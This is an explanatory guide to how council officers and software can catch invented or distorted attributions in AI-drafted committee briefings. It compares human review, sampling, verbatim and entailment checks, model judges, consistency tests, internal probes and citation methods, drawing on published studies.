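In an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when people look at the evidence. For *To Believe or Not To Believe*, they gave 162 people 15 AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. They had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible errors, such as the wrong country for a study.

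One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search tool matched most closely to the answer. The last group saw an AI model's explanation.

| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
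| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues published, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy between the three groups could be due to chance, but the groups differed greatly in how many wrong answers they caught. People who read an AI explanation accepted nearly every answer. Because most answers were right, their overall accuracy was respectable even though they missed more than half of the wrong ones. They were also just as confident as the other groups.

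The test put the explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, while participants believed the model was checking the answers. An officer who asks the drafting assistant why it listed Nair as an objector could easily get a similar justification.

The group with three paragraphs did well, which suggests that an officer can search a long document for the right place to read. For answers that combined several points, though, the full article gave clearly better results than the AI explanation. It also gave somewhat better results than the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. Hale's letter is short enough to read in full, and a search for "high street" might miss his condition about loading.

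Even with the full article, people missed about a quarter of the errors, and the researchers had already excluded participants who didn't open the evidence. Most of the planted errors were also more obvious than a question misreported as an objection. People checking real briefings may therefore miss a larger share of claims whose meaning has shifted, although officers know their town better than the participants knew wildlife conservation.

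Human review can still remove most errors. *For the record*, a review article on voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Checking everything or checking a sample

Checking takes long enough that people are tempted to skip some of it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that checking can use up the hours that AI tools save. The CSIRO participants needed about 46 seconds per answer with the full article, but they had only three short articles to read. An officer who has to find each letter in a large file might need, say, four minutes per attribution. At those speeds, checking a slide deck with 20 attributions would take about 15 to 80 minutes.

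Checking by hand also costs little money. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of software for tracing claims, reports that human checking cost $1.65 per claim on one set of documents and $2.41 on another. At those rates, checking 20 attributions would cost between $33 and $48.

An officer in a hurry might check a random sample instead. If one of a deck's N attributions is false and the officer checks n of them, the chance of missing the false one is 1 − n/N. An officer who checks five out of 20 has a 75% chance of missing it.

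| Attributions checked, out of 20 | Chance of missing it if one is false | Chance of missing all of them if three are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% |
| 15 | 25% | 1% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume the officer never makes a mistake. A checker who catches 74% of errors, as the CSIRO group with the full article did, would miss a single false attribution 26% of the time when checking all 20, and 63% of the time when checking only ten. A second checker with the same skill would reduce the 26% to about 7% if the two made mistakes independently, but they probably wouldn't, because the same plausible sentence can fool both.

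Sampling is much better for finding out whether a writer or tool habitually invents things than for finding every invention. Desmarais reported that Vandermeersch had false quotations in 15 of 53 newsletter posts. An editor who checked every quotation in five randomly chosen posts would have had an 83% chance of finding at least one that was false, and checking ten posts would have raised the chance to 98%. Finding one would have been reason enough to stop the newsletter, but correcting it would have required checking the remaining posts too.

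For a committee briefing, the officer should check every named objection, because each one could affect the decision and there are usually few of them. Checking sixty at four minutes each takes four hours. If nobody has the time, the officer can check every objection that could trigger an inquiry or change the recommendation, and sample the rest. Finding one invented objection in the sample is a good reason to check them all.

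A check that starts from the slide can't find a real objection that the slide leaves out. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. So the officer also has to start from the letters and minutes, and check that each letter and each speaker appears on the slide. With the bus-lane papers this takes a minute or two, and it would also show that the slide has an objector with no letter.

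## Checking attributions by machine

Software can search the town's papers far faster than an officer can read them, but each method catches only some kinds of error. Any method that judges meaning will also flag some true statements.

### Matching quotations

The simplest check, a verbatim match, needs no AI. Its inputs are the draft and the source documents.

1. List every run of words inside quotation marks.
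2. Remove trivial differences between the texts, such as capital letters, line breaks and the shape of the quotation marks.
3. Search each document for the same words in the same order.
4. Report where they occur, or that they are missing.

The quotation "The lane will kill the high street" doesn't appear in any of the bus-lane papers, so the program flags it. The same search of Scott Shambaugh's blog would have caught the false quotations in Ars Technica. The slide's other three claims have no quotation marks, so this method can't test them.

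An exact search also flags harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling. A near-verbatim match allows for these by finding the most similar passage in the source and accepting the quotation if enough words are the same. This can let through a serious error. Suppose Hale's letter reads "I support the lane if vans may load before 10 a.m." and the slide quotes him as writing "I oppose the lane if vans may load before 10 a.m." Ten of the 11 words, or 91%, are the same, so a program with a 90% threshold would accept the quotation.

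Developers usually set such thresholds by trial. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a program that combines exact matches, near matches and arithmetic checks into one score. Its developers chose the threshold on one set of human-labelled answers and tested it on another, so that they couldn't tune it to the test set. For quotations, showing a person every near match with the differing words marked is safer.

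Even an exact match can leave out a condition, as it would if the slide quoted only "I support the lane".

### Testing paraphrases for entailment

To check a paraphrase, the program has to test whether the source entails the claim, meaning that a reader of the source would have to accept it. The program uses a classifier trained on many labelled pairs of passages to estimate how likely it is that the source entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

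*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents a complete checker built around such a classifier. The checker takes a draft and one source document as input.

1. A language model splits the draft into single claims, keeping the original wording.
2. The program cuts the source into pieces of five sizes, from the whole document down to sixteenths, which makes 31 pieces in all.
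3. The classifier compares every claim with every piece.
4. The program scores each claim by taking the highest probability of entailment from any piece and subtracting the highest probability of contradiction from any piece.
5. If any claim scores zero or less, the program flags the draft. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores, and flags the draft if the mean is below about 0.5.

The table runs the bus-lane slide through both methods. The probabilities are illustrative.

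| Claim | Verbatim match | Entailment | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz objects to the lane | Nothing to match | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Nair wrote to oppose the lane | Nothing to match | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Hale said, "The lane will kill the high street" | Missing | 0.02 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| Hale supports the lane if vans may load before 10 a.m. | Nothing to match | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

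The program flags the slide because two claims score below zero. If the officer deletes those two and runs the check again, the result depends on the score for the claim about Ruiz. That claim scores 0.20, which makes the geometric mean 0.43, so the program still flags the slide. If the classifier gave the claim 0.30 instead, the mean would be 0.53 and the slide would pass even though it still reported a question as an objection.

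The best version of this checker caught 96% of the faulty news summaries, and 64% of its flags were right. When Oukelmoun and colleagues gave the classifier each summary whole, it caught only 52%, though 83% of its flags were right. The comparison doesn't show how much splitting the claims helped, because the second test also left the source in one piece. On summaries of dialogue, which are closer to meeting minutes, the best version caught 94% of the faulty ones, but only 22% of its flags were right. The language models that split the claims were small ones from 2024.

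Splitting can introduce errors. A program might split Hale's position into "Tom Hale supports the lane" and "Vans may load before 10 a.m.", which turns his condition into a separate fact. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires every name in a sentence to appear in at least one claim. That rule is too weak for attributions. "Hale wrote that the lane would cost shops a fifth of their trade" could become "Hale wrote about the lane" and "The lane would cost shops a fifth of their trade". The first claim keeps his name, which satisfies the rule, but the second presents his opinion as a fact.

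A better splitter repeats the name in every claim that depends on it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark words the model inferred from context, so a reviewer can see which parts of the claim are less certain.

If a council has thousands of documents, the program has to search for relevant passages before it can test a claim. *HalluHard* (2026) points out that such a checker can reject a true claim because its search missed the right passage, or accept a false one because an ambiguous passage seems to support it. If somebody had filed Hale's letter under another scheme, the checker might miss it and flag the only correct claim on the slide.

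### Keeping the speaker in the test

Suppose the slide credits Ruiz with the words "if vans may load before 10 a.m.", which come from Hale's letter. A verbatim match that searches all the papers finds the words there and accepts the quotation without checking who wrote them. An entailment test makes the same mistake if the splitter has dropped Ruiz's name, because the papers do contain the condition.

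Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, demonstrate the problem with a made-up debate about office spending. One speaker wants to spend more on doughnuts, another calls this a waste of money, and a third would prefer pastries. The researchers scored four summaries on two standard measures, similarity in meaning and shared word pairs. They then scored similarity in meaning for each speaker separately and averaged the results.

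| Summary | Similar meaning, whole text | Shared word pairs, whole text | Similar meaning, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| First two speakers' opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Third speaker left out | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Honest paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

Both measures of the whole text rank the swapped summary above the honest paraphrase, because the swapped summary reuses the original words but credits them to the wrong people. For the per-speaker score, a language model extracts everything the summary credits to one person, and the program compares the extract with what that person said. This score ranks the swapped summary below the paraphrase, but only by 0.06, so a threshold strict enough to reject every swap would probably reject some fair paraphrases too.

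A town could get most of the benefit by storing each letter and spoken remark with its author's name, then searching only the words of the person named on the slide. The result would depend on those names being right. If the transcription software had labelled Ruiz's question as Hale's, a slide that credited Hale with the question would pass the check.

### A second model as judge

Another method is to give a second language model the sources and the draft and ask it to find unsupported statements. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used a short prompt of this kind with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model returned a reason for its judgement and the exact words at fault, or "none". A program can highlight those words for the reviewer. But the prompt limited each model to the first error it could find, so an officer using it on the bus-lane slide would have to correct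 one claim and run the prompt again to find the next.

A judge can also look for one kind of error at a time. Ramnath and colleagues gave four models examples of each error in their list, then asked them to find that error in the conversation summaries that people had annotated. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a judge catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Random guessing would score 50%.

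| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped speakers | 71% | 73% |
| A speaker's remark presented as fact | 78% | 57% |
| Changed meaning, such as a question turned into a statement | 55% | 52% |

Both judges did little better than chance on changed meaning, the category that includes Ruiz's question. The researchers suspect the models accepted changes that the fairly strict annotators did not. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

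*FACTWASH* (2026) describes a checker for AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact. Its tests for lost hedges and lost attributions stopped improving at catching about half of the cases. A separate detector, for claims that the source never supported, raised 14 flags, of which 8 were correct, and missed 19 of the 27 unsupported claims. These numbers are too small for precise rates, but they suggest that such errors are hard to catch even with a tool built to find them.

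### Asking the same question again

If a model has invented a source, it may invent a different one next time. A consistency check needs only a question and access to the model. The program asks the question several times in separate sessions, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread. One such measure is semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

In a simple version, p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the officer asks five times for the date of Nair's letter. Five different dates give an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61. Four matching dates and one different one give 0.50, and five matching dates give 0. High entropy is a reason to look for the letter.

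A low score is much weaker evidence that the letter exists. The model receives the same minutes with Nair's name in them and the same "Objections" heading in every session, so it could produce the same false objection each time. Consistency checks also raise many false alarms when a model can word a true summary in several ways. Oukelmoun and colleagues tested a version that compares a summary with five alternatives. It caught at least 98% of faulty news summaries, but more than four in ten of its flags were wrong.

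### Detectors that read the model's internal state

A language model represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The experiments with familiar and unfamiliar names found that these numbers contain signs of whether a model recognises a person. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues used the same kind of information to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025).

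Their simplest detector, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers from a layer near the end of the model, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. To find the weights, the team had several models write long factual answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not, and the probe was trained to predict these labels. In use, the probe gives each name or citation the highest probability of any of its pieces.

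The researchers measured how often each detector scored a randomly chosen invented item higher than a randomly chosen real one. For long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe did so 87% of the time, a version that also made small adjustments to the model did so 90% of the time, and semantic entropy did so 71% of the time. The adjusted version caught 72% of invented items when set to wrongly flag 10% of real ones. The labelling process was itself imperfect. In a test with 904 planted errors, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

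*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) reports that probes achieve results comparable to those from repeated questioning while using up to 100 times less computation.

Neither advantage helps much with Nair's letter. Nair is a real resident and the lane is a real proposal, so the error is a false relation between real things. Obeso and colleagues identify such relations as the main gap in their method. They also trained their probes on facts about the world and did not design them to find statements that conflict with a supplied document. A probe would be better suited to an invented journal article, like the one credited to Robert Berman.

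A council that rents a commercial assistant can't read its internal state, but it could pass the finished draft through an open model fitted with a probe, because probes trained on one model worked nearly as well on text written by other models. Using a probe to stop the model from answering is less attractive because, in the team's tests, reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also blocked about half of the correct answers.

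### How good the best checkers are

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe an AI-drafted message that credited a lawyer with an appeal he had written about but never argued. The message read naturally, and their company had already sent it when their checker flagged the claim.

The checker runs each part of a claim through two fast models. Unless both confidently find the claim supported, it also uses a third, slower model, and it counts a contradiction only when two models agree. On LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document, its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, about the same as the best score published by mid-November 2026. Its scores ranged from 60% to 91% across the benchmark's 11 sets of claims, with 80% on a set of meeting summaries.

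When both fast models confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but they did so for only a fifth of the claims. On a sample of 2,992, the third model alone was about as accurate as the whole system, although the system does keep a record of the evidence behind each verdict.

A good benchmark score may not carry over to ordinary documents. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, studied academic papers that misreport what their sources found, with or without quotation marks. Their models classified each citation by whether the source supported it, contradicted it or lacked the information. The main measure was macro-F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, averaged over the three answers.

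After extra training, a small Qwen model scored 87% on claims that researchers had already reduced to single statements. A model trained the same way scored about 51% on 222 citations from real journals, and 24% on citations that the source contradicted or only partly supported. These are the citations most like Ruiz's objection, because the source exists and is on the right subject.

Before the extra training, the Qwen model labelled 87% of the simplified claims as supported. It accepted a claim that 90% of cot deaths occur before the age of six months, apparently because the source summary was also about cot death, although the summary contained neither figure. A checker that makes this mistake would accept "Ana Ruiz objects to the lane" because the minutes mention both her and the lane.

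Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn against comparing scores from different benchmarks. In one of their examples, the same detection on the same text scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether errors are marked by letter, word, name or sentence. A council choosing a checker would learn more from trying it on 50 of its own old briefings than from comparing published scores.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

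An AI tool can also attach references to a draft, which gives a reviewer somewhere to start. Some tools write each sentence and its reference together. Others finish the draft first, then search for a source to cite for each sentence, which is called post-hoc citation.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four generation-time and four post-hoc citation methods, nearly all using the same small Llama model. They measured coverage (the share of the right references that appeared) and correctness (which also penalizes wrong references). The table gives results for the most advanced methods on open questions and for the approaches on a set of factual claims.

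| Test | Citing while writing: coverage | Correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| Factual claims | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Human raters then checked the answers for references that were made up or came from outside the supplied collection. They found such references in 41% of the answers that cited while writing and 37% of those that added references later. These averages include methods that did no search. Searching made a bigger difference than timing. On the factual claims, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citing while writing.

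Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after drafting for high-stakes work, mainly because this covers more of the text. In a briefing, this carries a risk that their scores don't capture. If the draft already says that Nair wrote to oppose the lane, the tool searches for a source to support that sentence. Only the minutes name her, so the slide could end up citing a real page that lists her as absent. A tool that tests entailment before attaching the reference might reject it, but one that looks for similar words could easily attach it and make the slide more convincing.

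### Copying quotations from the source

A program can prevent invented quotations by taking the words from the source instead of letting the model write them. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system for summarising several documents. The model extracts claims from each document, and for each claim it copies the supporting passage and names the document. Ordinary code then searches the document for the passage's position, because models miscount. The system keeps the quotation separate from the claim, so rewording the claim can't alter the quoted words.

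In a stricter version, the model would only choose a numbered sentence, and the program would paste it in. The model could still pick the wrong sentence, but it could not put "The lane will kill the high street" into Hale's letter. Few researchers have worked on quotation. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on linking AI text to evidence, of which 13% deal with quoting and 75% with citing.

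Even when quotations are copied exactly, the model still chooses which ones to use. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarise 50 debates in the European Parliament. With four of them, when a person spoke affected how accurately the summary represented them, and two small models often left out people from the middle of the debate. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention did not fix this. Summarising each speech separately, then combining the results by theme, reduced the problem. For the bus lane slide, the program could extract one passage from each letter and speaker before anyone decides what to include.

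A copied sentence can also lose its context. "What about the loading bays?" would be an exact quotation from Ruiz, but listing it under "Objections" would misrepresent her. Showing the surrounding sentences would help a reviewer, but not a committee member who sees only the slide.

The model still writes the words around the quotation. It could introduce Hale's real sentence with "Hale attacked the scheme", and the quotation would still pass the verbatim check. *Attributable by Construction* acknowledges that finding a quotation doesn't guarantee that it supports the claim beside it, so the system tests for support when it selects claims and again after it rewrites them. Those tests can fail in the same ways as any other check on meaning.

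### False alarms and the reviewer's workload

Suppose a council's briefings contain 200 attributions, 10 of them false, and a checker correctly classifies 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attributions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| True attributions | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

The checker raises 28 flags, and only 9 of them (32%) are correct. Most are false alarms because there are 19 times as many true attributions as false ones. In general, if p is the share of attributions that are false, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of true ones that it wrongly flags, then:

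share of flags that are correct = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

With the same checker, about 8% of the flags would be correct if only two of the 200 attributions were false, compared with 79% if 60 were false. So as the drafting tool improves, reviewers spend more of their time on false alarms.

The checker still saves time, because checking 28 flags at four minutes each takes just under two hours, compared with more than 13 hours for all 200 attributions. But the reviewer can also make mistakes. If they perform like the participants in the CSIRO experiment who had the full article, they will recognise about seven of the nine flagged attributions that are false and wrongly reject about two of the 19 that are true. The finished briefings would then contain about three false attributions and lack two true ones.

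Real checkers may do worse than 90%. Hobbs and Hinson found that each of their two fast models accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. At those rates, the same 200 attributions would again produce about 28 flags, but only seven would be correct, and three false attributions would get through. The reviewer would have the same amount of work and no sign that the checker was worse.

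False alarms also lead people to ignore a checker, as Hobbs and Hinson warn. If the 28 flags come in random order, there is a 30% chance that the first three are all false alarms, and a busy officer might stop checking after those.

Some apparent false alarms are useful. Fact-checkers working on *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A council's "false alarms" might likewise include defensible sentences that could be clearer.

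A second checker can help reviewers decide which flags to examine first. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, one checker flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims and another flagged 11.0%. Their flags overlapped on 8.7% of the claims, and 31.1% had at least one flag. A reviewer could start with the claims that both checkers flagged, but stopping there would mean accepting every claim that only one had flagged.

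When reviewing a committee briefing, the officer should start with the quotations that an exact search could not find in the source, since there are few innocent explanations for these. The officer should still open the source for the most important objections, even if the checker has passed them.

A program can also look for omissions by checking the slide for each letter or remark in turn. GPT-5 did this fairly well in the tests by Ramnath and colleagues, with a balanced accuracy of 83% at finding remarks missing from a summary, its best result for any type of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 60%.
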